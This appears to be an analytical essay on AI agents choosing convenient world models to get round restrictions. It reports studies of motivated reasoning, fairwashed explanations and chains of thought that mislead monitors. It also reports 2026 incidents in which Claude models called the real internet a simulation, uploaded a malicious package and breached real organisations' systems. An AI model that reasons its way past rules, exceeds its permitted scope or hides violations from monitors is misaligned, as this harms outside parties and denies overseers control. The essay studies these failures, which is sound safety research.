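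In *Stretching the Truth*, Schweitzer and Hsee (2002) kept the motive the same and varied how uncertain the facts were. Participants played someone selling a used car and knew its mileage only as a range. Those given a wide range made more favourable claims about the mileage than those given a narrow one. A wide range resembles a tie, since every figure within it fits what the seller knows, but further evidence, such as a service record, could narrow it. The experiment also measured what sellers told buyers, which may differ from what they believed.

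In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let people avoid learning how their choice would affect a stranger. In the first version, one player chose between taking \$6 and leaving the stranger \$1, or taking \$5 and leaving the stranger \$5. Of 19 players, 14 (74%) chose the even split. In the second version, there was a 50% chance that the stranger's two payoffs had been swapped, so that taking \$6 would leave the stranger \$5. Players could click a button to find out at no cost, but 14 of 32 did not. In the 16 games where the payoffs had not been swapped, only 6 players (38%) chose the even split.

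These groups were small, but a later meta-analysis supports the result. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) covers 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. About 40% avoided the free information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everybody had it. Some of these people may not have bothered to click. Still, they could have resolved their uncertainty by clicking, whereas an agent with two empirically equivalent models has no evidence available that would tell them apart, so it can remain uncertain without avoiding anything.

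### Explanations chosen for how they look

The same kind of selection can happen in statistics without any self-deception. Suppose a bank uses a lending model that nobody can interpret and publishes a simpler model to explain it. Many simple models imitate the original about equally well, and some make it look fairer than others. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji et al., 2019) showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. Its program generates many short lists of if-then rules and searches for one that both matches the original model's decisions and treats two groups alike. The program's score therefore has the same form as the earlier formula, which adds a term for value to a term for fit.

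They tried this on census data about income and on records used to predict reoffending. For the income model, they found rules that agreed with it on about 90% of decisions but showed a much smaller gap between men and women.

The explanation and the original cannot be empirically equivalent, because a model that treats the groups more equally must decide some cases differently. Suppose the original approves 20 percentage points more men than women, the explanation approves 5 points more, and the cases include equal numbers of men and women. The two models must disagree on at least 7.5% of all cases. An auditor would find these disagreements by running both models, but not by looking only at the explanation and its overall accuracy.

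### Language models that argue for what they learned to do

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of thought before they answer, leaving a record of how they justify a choice. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained the small model Llama 3 8B by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. In one setting, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In four others, they rewarded it for recommending a risky option, a safe option, an immediate payoff and a delayed payoff, respectively. They then gave each trained model a "constitution", a list of principles calling for the opposite behaviour.

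As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and argued more often that they were following it. For example, when one constitution asked for the option with the greatest long-term benefit, a model trained to prefer immediate payoffs recommended the immediate one, arguing in part that "I may not even need it in a year". To measure the trend, Howe and Carroll had a stronger model score each chain of thought from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers independently scored 50 examples, matching the stronger model's score exactly in 27 and coming within one point in 46.

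They also tested whether the reasoning could mislead a monitor, the original Llama model. In a growing number of cases, the monitor recognised a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. A larger monitor made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

The competing interpretations here were far from equally well supported. The small monitor could often tell that an answer broke the rules from the answer alone, so the category was clear enough and the model had stretched it. The main set-up also encourages after-the-fact justification, because the prompt asks the model what it thinks is right before taking it through the principles. When Howe and Carroll just told the models to follow the constitution, the models complied more, but compliance still fell during training in most settings. Howe and Carroll trained only one type of model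 and ran each experiment once. All their training examples rewarded behaviour that the constitution later forbade, which they admit is unlikely at a leading AI company.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions, once plainly and once with a hint that pointed to one of the answers. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a label in the prompt. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted answer and "aligned" if it would have given that answer anyway. The written reasoning may look the same in both cases, and they kept only responses whose reasoning didn't mention the hint.

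They then trained probes, which are small statistical models that read a network's internal activations, to distinguish the cases. The probes could partly predict which responses would be motivated even before the model had written any reasoning. Their average chance of ranking a random motivated case above a random other one ranged from 65% to 82%, where guessing gives 50%. At the end of the reasoning, the probes did better than a language model that read the whole text, though only slightly for one of the three models.

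Motivated responses were more frequent on common-sense questions than on algebra, as expected if looser questions leave more room for motivated reasoning. But the questions have correct answers, and the model gains nothing by agreeing with the hint. An expert's opinion is also evidence, so switching to it may be reasonable even if hiding the reason is not. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the hint influenced answers without the model disclosing it than that the model was pursuing a goal.

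### Mythos 5 and the internet it called a simulation

The most detailed evidence about AI agents comes from security tests that went wrong. Anthropic regularly gives its Claude models hacking exercises in which they must find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. In four incidents, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it broke into the systems of real organisations. The model could suppose either that everything it reached was part of the exercise, which made breaking in its task, or that the internet was real, which meant it was attacking strangers.

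Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, described three of these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic revised that judgement, finding recklessness and what it calls biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed.

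In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. According to Anthropic's first account, Mythos 5 had noted early on that this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

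Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had seen. It gave separate instances of the model each output from the run, one at a time and without the surrounding context, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in the other 27% it didn't address the question.

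The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the separate instances had not read the instructions. The model was right to treat a statement that there is no internet access as good evidence for a simulation. But the full context also contained all the earlier signs that the internet was real, and such signs should add up. If each of 1,000 independent outputs is only 1% more probable on the real internet than in a simulation, they multiply the odds that the internet is real by about 21,000. The actual outputs are not independent, since one elaborate simulation could explain many of them at once. Even so, it's hard to see how an unbiased reader could have grown more confident in the simulation as the run continued.

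Mythos 5 did become more confident. The investigators paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 of 1,881 and was near zero when the model uploaded the package, then later recovered to about 30%. The model also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13%, when the investigators said that its operators would not read the reply.

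In some answers, the model conceded a small chance of real harm. When the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2% after the follow-up question.

### Beliefs that changed conduct and beliefs that did not

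A goal can get around a rule through the choice of a world model only if that world model affects what the agent does. Anthropic tested this by editing the record just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, adding signs that the connection was real, and letting the model continue from there. The share of runs in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, stayed at about 45%. In one run it wrote that this "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

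Telling Mythos 5 outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those runs it searched for a simulated place to upload it instead. The model's stated belief therefore seems to have had little influence on its behavior except when the evidence was unambiguous. If an agent acts the same way whether it says the world is real or simulated, its choice of description cannot explain the action.

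Another model in the incidents, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, lost its assigned target when the target shut down partway through the exercise. The model then spent roughly 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) working out whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. At the time, it interpreted 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while a separate instance that saw each item on its own interpreted 66% that way. When the investigators replayed this stage, the model concluded in 75% of runs that it was in a simulation.

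Later in the original run, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When the investigators replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop was partly luck. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning. It backed off in every run when the sentence said that the situation was real, in 14% of runs when the sentence was neutral, and in none when the sentence said that the internet was a simulation. In this model, unlike in Mythos 5, the stated belief controlled the action.

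It is less clear whether its goal had produced that belief. When the investigators asked, the model acknowledged at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of answers it switched to saying that the environment was real. In another experiment, they showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. It attacked nothing, but in every run it began looking for other targets that might be simulated. This resembles the planner described earlier, which redescribes a blocked act until a filter accepts it, except that this model looked for a different act that would be permitted.

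Anthropic warns that edited records may make a model behave in unusual ways, and that the model may partly be continuing the misconduct already in them. Other language models graded most of the results, so the company trusts differences between conditions more than the exact percentages. It also used tools that translate a network's internal activations into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation contained a sign that the environment was real. These translations can include fabricated content, and the company regards the result as only weak evidence that the model doubted its own claim.

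### A real company, counted as part of the exercise

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get into the fictional company's system, found a real company with nearly the same name, and downloaded and altered that company's user records. When questioned afterwards, it said in 89% of answers that this was a real operating company and in 75% that it was authorised to enter the system. It usually said the organisers had probably arranged this with the company, since the site was reachable from the exercise network.

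Anthropic edited this record too, and measured how often the model went on to interact with the company's system:

| Addition to the record | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned or tried to bypass access controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| A note from the operator that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% |

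Evidence about permission changed the model's conduct a lot, while more evidence that the company was real changed it very little, because the model already believed that. Its conduct therefore depended on how it classified the target, and it had chosen the convenient classification without checking. It questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When the investigators asked exactly who had granted the authorisation, it admitted in every answer that its actions were not permitted.

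The two descriptions, "arranged with the organisers" and "unrelated to the exercise", may predict the same web pages, but they differ on whether there was a past agreement. Like the players who did not click the button, the model could have resolved its uncertainty, in this case by messaging the operator.

Some models also redefined the forbidden act. In one of 12 simulated scenarios that Anthropic built to draw out biased reasoning, a model argued that "publishing a package to a registry isn't really 'attacking' the registry". This argument changes what counts as "attacking" but doesn't change any prediction about what the package will do once somebody installs it. Of the company's examples, it is the closest to calling a linked process part of oneself. But the ban on attacks is much less open to interpretation than the ban on creating agents, because it is meant to protect other people's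 systems, and a malicious package harms them under either reading of the word.

The company also searched its models' reinforcement learning records for milder cases, in which a model recognised a constraint and argued its way past it. It found them in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes. In about 13% of the flagged episodes for Mythos 5, the model decided that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules. In 42%, it reasoned that the tests would not check. In the company's example of this reasoning, the model admits that it is technically breaking the instruction, so it does not need a convenient world model. The model argued that the situation was not real in only 0.5% of the flagged episodes.

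### Permission to stop, and the effect of training

A model with no acceptable way to end its task has more to gain from a convenient belief. Anthropic changed the internal research model's instructions to let it end the exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason why a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. The model then gave up within four turns in every run from the point where its target shut down, and within ten turns in 40% of runs from the point where it was deliberating about the internet.

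The fourth incident suggests the same conclusion. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but a separate configuration error stopped the command from working. The model tried seven more times during the run. In the meantime, it broke into an outside system that it took to be part of the exercise, though it never called its environment a simulation.

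Training also affects these behaviours. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic had early versions of exercises that set the model an impossible task and reward it only for accepting failure. Anthropic left them out of the final version, partly because employees found the version without them more useful, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained two versions from the same point midway through training, where biased reasoning averaged about 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. The version given more of these exercises ended at about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged below 2.

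The company found no single cause for the bias, and the milder forms did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on. One possible contributor is that many training environments are simulations. In one, Mythos 5 correctly believed it was in a sandbox and used that to justify paying with a colleague's credit card. A model with this history may strongly expect to be in a simulation from the start, without any motive for believing so. That would explain some of what Mythos 5 said, but not why its reading of the evidence changed after it had committed to a plan.

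The same difficulty affects Anthropic's attempts to reproduce the behaviour. In 150 simulated runs of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every run with such an action, the model said that at least some of what it encountered was fake. Because the runs were simulated, they cannot show how often a model would wrongly reach the same conclusion in a real environment.

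The convenient account can also persuade whoever checks the model's reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1% of actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the system flagged about 50%. Howe and Carroll had found the same pattern with a much smaller model.

### The UK replays

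Mythos 5 also acted against real people in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and described the project's maintainer as a simulated character. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

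Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulator. Models on long tasks periodically replace their working record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information, for example that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

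With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run that continued. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause real harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

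These results look worse than Anthropic's, in which a single flat statement stopped the original attack. The position of the information may explain part of the difference, because a warning inside a summary soon has many turns after it. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of its scope immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action.

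Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. They identified 15 types of justification that they considered clearly invalid, all of which supported that conclusion. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. Less capable models from the same company made fewer such errors, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers conclude that Mythos 5's reasoning was motivated, probably by the drive to complete its task. However, they had no access to details of its training and call their evidence about the cause indirect.

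Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit thought about harm to real people. In the other runs, the models never raised the issue, so they didn't dismiss the harm by conveniently deciding that the maintainer wasn't real.

The researchers then built 100 new scenarios to see how general the problem was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models ranged from 0% to 8%. The newer Claude models were among the best, but they suspected much more often that they were taking an alignment test, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement is real. Both organisations have arranged for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, to review the transcripts.

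### The nearest approaches to a tie

One of the invalid justifications comes close to a tie. Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the software project and inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. The file therefore supported neither explanation over the other, but the model counted it in favour of the one that allowed the attack. The tie was only over this piece of evidence, and other evidence did distinguish the two explanations.

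The simulation hypothesis also became harder to test as the runs went on. An ordinary practice network would not be expected to produce genuine security certificates, so finding one is evidence against being in such a network. But the internal research model came to believe in a complete replica of the internet, which could explain the certificate. If the replica were perfect, it would send the agent exactly what the real internet sends, so no output could count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis would then be the kind of rival that Kukla's algorithms produce.

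Even if no test could distinguish a perfect replica of the internet from the real one, the agent would have had no reason to favour the replica. Only the prior odds would count, and a company that builds security exercises is extremely unlikely to have copied the whole internet. The internal research model had not established that the replica was perfect either. It was still running tests and treating oddities, such as a reply that came back too fast, as evidence that it was in a replica.

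None of these agents faced a choice between world models that had been proven empirically equivalent. Mythos 5 and the internal research model misread evidence suggesting that they were on the real internet, and Opus 4.7 stretched the category of permitted targets to include a company it knew to be real. An experiment on true equivalence would need two world models that agree on every prediction, a rule that applies to the act under only one of them, and a reward that the experimenter can raise or remove.

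## Whether this is an error, and whether it is a separate escape route

If an experiment showed an agent adopting whichever of two equivalent models its reward favoured, it would not be obvious what the agent had done wrong, since it would have made no false prediction and ignored no evidence. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether people may let their wants settle a question that the evidence leaves open, and many think they may.

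### The case for letting a goal decide

William James gave the classic defence in *The Will To Believe*, an address first published in 1896. The mathematician W. K. Clifford had held that nobody should ever believe anything without enough evidence. James replied that gaining truth and avoiding error are separate aims. Someone who believes nothing avoids every error but also misses every truth, and James thought preferring this outcome only showed a strong fear of being duped.

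James calls a choice between two beliefs a genuine option if it is living, forced and momentous. A choice is living if both beliefs strike the person as real possibilities, forced if the person cannot avoid choosing, and momentous if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the decision is hard to reverse. When evidence cannot settle a genuine option, James says that our "passional nature" must decide it, because leaving the question open is also a decision and carries the same risk of missing the truth. His main example is religion. If religion is true, someone who waits for proof loses the good of faith as surely as someone who rejects religion.

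The program with the linked process could argue the same way. If it suspends judgement and does not start the second process, it earns 10 units, the same as if it had adopted the two-agent model. Its choice is therefore forced as far as the other 4 units are concerned.

The limits James sets on his argument count against the program, though. He thinks a choice is trivial if it can be reversed later, and the program can usually reverse a decision not to start the process by starting it tomorrow, if its operators agree. He also claims the right to choose his own form of risk where his stake is large enough, but the program would be choosing a risk for its operators, who presumably banned new agents because they expected to suffer the harm from one.

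James assumes that there is a truth to gain or miss. Carnap (1950), in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, denies this for some questions about what exists. We can answer "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" by looking, because we already have a language for talking about things such as paper and desks. Carnap calls this an internal question. Whether the world of things is itself real is an external question, and no observation bears on it. He treats it as a practical decision about whether to use the language of things, which may depend on how efficient, fruitful and simple that language is for our purposes.

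One of Carnap's examples from physics is close to a pair of empirically equivalent models. Every measurement gives a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers), so physicists could allow only rational coordinates without contradicting any observation. They use real numbers because ordinary geometry requires them. For instance, the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 has length $\sqrt2$, which is not such a fraction. On his view, "Would the second process be another agent?" has a definite answer within each model, and the choice between models is practical.

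Bird (2003) reports in *Carnap's internal and external questions* that most philosophers think Quine refuted Carnap's distinction, but argues that its central points survive. Even if they do, choosing a language is a practical decision, which has to be judged by a purpose. The program uses the one-agent language to schedule its work, while its operators used another to tell it what not to do. The one-agent language makes scheduling simpler, but that is no reason to think it serves the operators' purpose.

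Ludwig (2015), in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal*, finds such choices throughout science. A zoo with Bengal and Sumatran tigers has one tiger species if animals that can produce fertile offspring together belong to the same species, but two if a species is the smallest group with a distinguishing feature and a shared line of descent. Biologists choose between these definitions according to what they want to explain, which depends partly on what people care about. For example, the interbreeding definition separates two species of mosquito that look alike, which helped explain where malaria occurred in Europe. We count this as a success partly because we care about human disease.

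People usually give evidence and explanatory power priority over social values because the first two lead to the truth. Ludwig says that if there is more than one correct way to divide up the world, we can't use that argument to choose between them, and he sees no good reason to exclude social values from the choice.

One of Ludwig's cases resembles the program's situation. The Alabama sturgeon is a critically endangered fish that lives only in a small part of the lower Alabama River. Recognising it as a distinct species would put it on the Endangered Species List and trigger conservation measures, which an industrial group along the river strongly opposed. The dispute over its status lasted until a lawsuit in 2000 secured its protection. Ludwig uses the case to show that classifications have consequences outside science. He doesn't say that the group's interests were a good reason to deny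 that the fish was a species, and he warns against accepting every social value in every context.

Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a near consensus among specialists that the ideal of value-free science is untenable. But he treats which social and ethical values may enter scientific reasoning, and when, as a separate question. Anyone defending the program would have to argue that an agent's gain from an act is a proper reason to classify the act as permitted, which James, Carnap and Ludwig do not argue.

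### The case against

*Inductive risk* (Dressel 2022) sets out the two main worries of defenders of value-free science. One is wishful thinking, since the fact that something would be good is no evidence that it is true. The program can partly avoid this charge by admitting that its gain is not evidence and that it chose by gain only because the evidence could not distinguish the models. But then it has no reason to become more confident in the one-agent model, so the odds it assigns to the models should not change.

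The other worry is that experts who let their own values shape their findings restrict what other people can choose, without those people's consent. This applies well to the program, because if the operators rely on its count of agents and it reports that no new agent exists, they lose the chance to refuse one.

Dressel still thinks that an ideal scientist should sometimes use social or ethical values, because of what philosophers call inductive risk. Scientists accept hypotheses without certainty, so they must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Brown considers this arguably the strongest argument against value-free science. It gives the program little help. Suppose breaking the ban costs 100 units and starting the second process gains 4. The program should then start it only if it thinks the chance that this breaks the ban is below 4%, which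 even odds between the models do not allow. (This assumes that there is a right answer about which the program could be mistaken.)

Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, grant that science cannot be value-free and that value-free science might not be desirable, but argue that scientists should act as if science should be value-free. They recommend removing what they call bifurcation points, steps at which people with different values draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence. The program's count of agents is such a point, because a program that earns more by expanding would count one agent, while an auditing program that earns a bonus for every violation would count two from the same logs.

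Stronger evidence removes many bifurcation points, but it cannot remove an exact tie. Splitting a concept sometimes helps. Two researchers who disagree about how much poverty a country has may find that one is measuring whether people can afford certain goods and the other is comparing their incomes with everyone else's. If they treat these as separate concepts, their conclusions no longer conflict. The two programs could likewise agree that there is one agent in one sense and two in another. But the ban uses only the word "agent", without specifying a sense, so somebody still has to decide which one applies.

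### Whales, dolphins and job titles

Bloggers have had a similar argument about animals. In *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014), Scott Alexander argues that the ancient Hebrews were not mistaken to call a whale a fish, and would not have been even if they had sequenced the genome of every sea animal. A commenter on *Are some categories (“whales as mammals”) more useful than others* points out that this does not make categories arbitrary. In Alexander's example, King Solomon has one ministry for water animals and another for land animals, and a Ministry of Mammals would not have served him well.

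In *Are Whales Fish?*, an essay extract in The MIT Press Reader, the philosopher John Dupré goes further. He suggests that whales really were fish when ordinary people classed them that way, and that they no longer are because almost all educated people now exclude them. On this view, usage decides whether whales are fish, but one speaker cannot change the answer for a single occasion. Likewise, the program's preference alone would not make the second process part of the program.

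Zack Davis, another blogger, answered Alexander in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), which he later described in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context* as a "stealth reply". Davis agrees that there can be more than one good way to group animals. Knowing that dolphins live in water lets us predict that they have fins and a streamlined shape. But anyone who predicts that they lay eggs because 97% of known fish species do will be wrong. A category has to capture some pattern in the world, and one that leads to worse predictions is worse in that respect.

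He illustrates the drawback with two groups of objects, each object described by three numbers. One group centres on (1, 2, 3) and the other on (2, 4, 6). Someone who keeps the groups apart and sees a first number of 2 predicts about 4 and 6 for the others. Someone who has merged the groups, with equally many objects from each, predicts the averages, 3 and 4.5. If a person claims to have merged the groups but still predicts 4 and 6, they have changed only the label and must still be storing the difference between the groups.

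The program with the one-agent model has changed only the label. To predict what the second machine will do if somebody pulls out the cable, it must still track the second process, even though it no longer calls that process an agent. Davis's charge of bad prediction therefore doesn't apply. The label matters only because the program uses it to apply the ban.

Relabelling can still harm other people's predictions. Davis imagines that two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a plain title, while the rest have high pay and a grand title. An applicant can then infer the pay from the title, which carries 0.92 bits of information about it. If half of the low-paid jobs are given a grand title, this falls to 0.25 bits. Operators who read "new agents: 0" in a report could lose information in the same way if they don't know how the program counts agents.

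Two of his other arguments apply even to an exact tie. He distinguishes wanting a model to predict certain things well from wanting the model itself to have certain features. A chemist may classify a pill as "not poison" because this helps predict what happens to people who take it. A company may classify it the same way because the manufacturer would sue if the company used the word "poison". The program's reason resembles the company's, since its gain from the one-agent model is a label.

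Davis also proposes a test: anyone who says that a choice of category is arbitrary should be content to let a coin decide it. The program fails this test, because a fair coin would give it an average of 12 units, while always choosing the one-agent model gives it 14. Its choice therefore can't be excused as arbitrary, but one could still defend it as James might, by admitting that the program's goal decided it.

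### Usefulness and commitments

People often have good reasons to prefer one of several equivalent models. It might be easier to calculate with, for example, or easier to explain. To separate such reasons from the wish to escape a restriction, we can ask how much the agent would prefer the model if nothing were forbidden. Let $V_M$ be the value available under model $M$ with the ban in place, and $U_M$ the value without it. The part of $M_1$'s advantage over $M_2$ that comes from the ban is

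$$(V_{M_1}-V_{M_2})-(U_{M_1}-U_{M_2})$$

Without the ban, the program would start the second process under either model and earn 14. The result is $(14-10)-(14-14)=4$, so the program's whole preference comes from escaping the ban. If the one-agent model also saved half a unit of planning time, the result would be $(14.5-10)-(14.5-14)=4$. The half unit is a legitimate gain in usefulness, and the other 4 still come from the escape.

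Even a program with an innocent reason for adopting the one-agent model may be wrong to use it to interpret the ban. Davis points out that giving an established word a new sense turns people's old sentences into different claims. His example is someone who arrives half an hour after the scheduled start and says that being "late" depends on where one draws the boundary. A person who had promised to be punctual would not have kept the promise by redefining the word. Carnap's freedom to choose a language lets an agent adopt one for its own work, but not change the meaning of instructions that somebody has already given in another.

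Sometimes, though, the instructions have no settled meaning for the case at hand. The operators may have learned "agent" from cases in which each agent had its own machine and task, and they may never have thought about linked processes. A commenter on *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* describes the same problem in contracts. The parties rely on natural concepts so that each can expect the other to mean the same thing. Where no such concept exists, they have to write out definitions in great detail, or a law or social norm has to supply the meaning.

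Courts also have to settle borderline classifications. *Cutting the World at Its Joints* (Najafi and Burnett, 2007) discusses an early nineteenth-century trial over whether a whale was legally a fish. Each side in a lawsuit can argue for the classification that suits it, but neither side decides the case. An agent that settles a borderline case in its own favour may have made no mistake about the world, but it has made a decision that belonged to the people who set the restriction.

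### Five ways around a restriction

The table compares motivated selection between equivalent models with four other ways an agent can get around a restriction. The five differ in what they require and how others might detect them.

| Route | Does it cost the agent predictive accuracy? | Would more data expose it? | Could an honest reasoner endorse it? | Does it need a change of goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
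| Motivated selection | No | No | The model, yes; escape as the reason for choosing it, no | No |
| Biased reading of evidence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Loophole under a fixed model | No | No, because nobody is mistaken about the act | Yes, as a reading of the rule's wording | No |
| Altering the rule | No | Yes, if a record of the original survives | No, as a way of complying with the original | Yes, if the rule is part of the goal |
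| Unmotivated concept change | No, and it often improves accuracy | Data often caused the change | Yes | No, though what the goal refers to may change |

Predictive accuracy and further data can correct a biased reading of the evidence, but not a motivated choice between models that make the same predictions. In the 2026 security tests, the agents that called the real internet a simulation had evidence to the contrary, and an unbiased reader of the same logs could have corrected them. By contrast, a reader of the program's logs could show that its choice of model was convenient, but not that the model was false.

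Launching an incorrigible program that someone else trained is a loophole in Hudson's stopgap ban, because it doesn't count as training under any model that fits the evidence. In the earlier notation, $C_M(h,a)=0$ for every such model $M$. With the linked process, $C_M(h,a)$ is 0 for one such model and 1 for another. The operators can close Hudson's loophole by adding launches to the ban. But if they add another word whose meaning depends on the model, such as "helper", the program under the ban can again choose the model that suits it.

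Some safeguards, such as the one in Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, only protect against changes to the agent's goal. Motivated selection leaves the goal unchanged, so these safeguards do not prevent it.

Concepts also change without any motive. *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025), a blog post on AI alignment, uses the hypothetical case of an agent given the goal of curing cancer in 1950. Medicine then treated cancer as one disease, but researchers later found that the word covers hundreds of distinct failures of genes and cells, so the meaning of "cure" had to change. Better evidence led to the new concept, as in de Blanc's ontological crises.

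The four tests work less well when one of two equivalent models is selected by accident during training. Such a choice does not reduce accuracy, more data will not expose it, and it requires no change of goal. An honest reasoner could also endorse either model. Telling whether a motive was involved requires changing the reward and seeing whether the choice changes too.

### Are exact ties too rare to matter?

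One might object that motivated selection hardly needs its own category if exact ties almost never occur. Laudan and Leplin argued that equivalence between scientific theories tends not to last, and none of the agents in the 2026 incidents faced an exact tie. We don't know how often deployed agents face one.

But ties should be more common among the concepts used in restrictions than among theories in physics. We can move the boundary of an agent, or change the default that separates harm from a failure to help, without changing any prediction. An agent can also construct a tie on purpose, as shown by Chen's method for moving content from the ontology into the laws.

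When the evidence against the permissive model is weak, even a very small weight on value is enough to make an agent choose that model. As the evidence accumulates, this motivated selection turns into biased reading of the evidence, with no natural boundary between the two. They are clearly separate only when the evidence is exactly balanced and will stay that way.

This reply applies to agents that choose or rewrite their models as they work, such as one like the ARC-AGI-3 agent if designers gave it a filter on its actions. It also applies to networks whose training on reward has shaped how they classify actions. It does not apply if designers have fixed both the agent's model and its categories, or if the restriction refers only to observable facts, such as a machine's address.

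### Is the rule just ambiguous?

Another objection is that a tie only shows the restriction was ambiguous. If "another agent" has no settled meaning for linked processes, the program has not got around the ban, because it was never clear whether the ban applied. On this view, the operators should write a better ban. *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* takes a similar view of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. According to the post, the agent is faithfully pursuing a definition that was too coarse. It argues that accurate prediction does not determine what a goal refers to, and that an optimising agent will exploit this freedom unless something else limits how it interprets the goal.

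This is largely right about the linked processes, but ambiguity alone does not explain why the program reads the ban in its own favour. Suppose it meets 20 unrelated borderline cases, and in each the rule has two equally good readings, one that permits a profitable act and one that forbids it. If the program chose by tossing a coin, it would permit all 20 acts about once in a million times. If it chooses by gain, it permits all 20 every time. The ambiguity makes both readings available, and the program's goal determines which one it picks. This part of the reply applies to any agent that interprets its own restrictions, but not to one whose operators decide each borderline case for it.

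Some ties do not involve ambiguity. In the earlier medical example, a rule forbids killing anyone who would otherwise live. The rule means the same in both models, so clearer wording would not help. The models differ on the factual question of whether the treatment kills patients who have a hidden trait, and an agent whose records contain only treatments and outcomes cannot answer it. The objection therefore fails for agents that apply counterfactual rules about harming, killing or preventing, at least where there is a definite fact they cannot discover.

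Rewriting a rule is not always an easy fix, either. If operators ban only acts they can observe, the agent may get around the new rule just as it could get around the ban on log entries.

### Would an agent that cared about the purpose use the gap?

Restrictions usually have a purpose. Suppose the operators banned new agents because they can supervise only one process at a time. Both models predict that the second process will need supervision, so under either model, a program that cares about supervision has a reason not to start it. The word "agent" is still open to interpretation, but the program has no reason to exploit that.

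This objection succeeds if the purpose is part of the agent's goal and concerns things on which the models agree. A program that subtracted more than 4 units for the loss of supervision would get less from the second process than from working alone, so it would gain nothing from the one-agent model.

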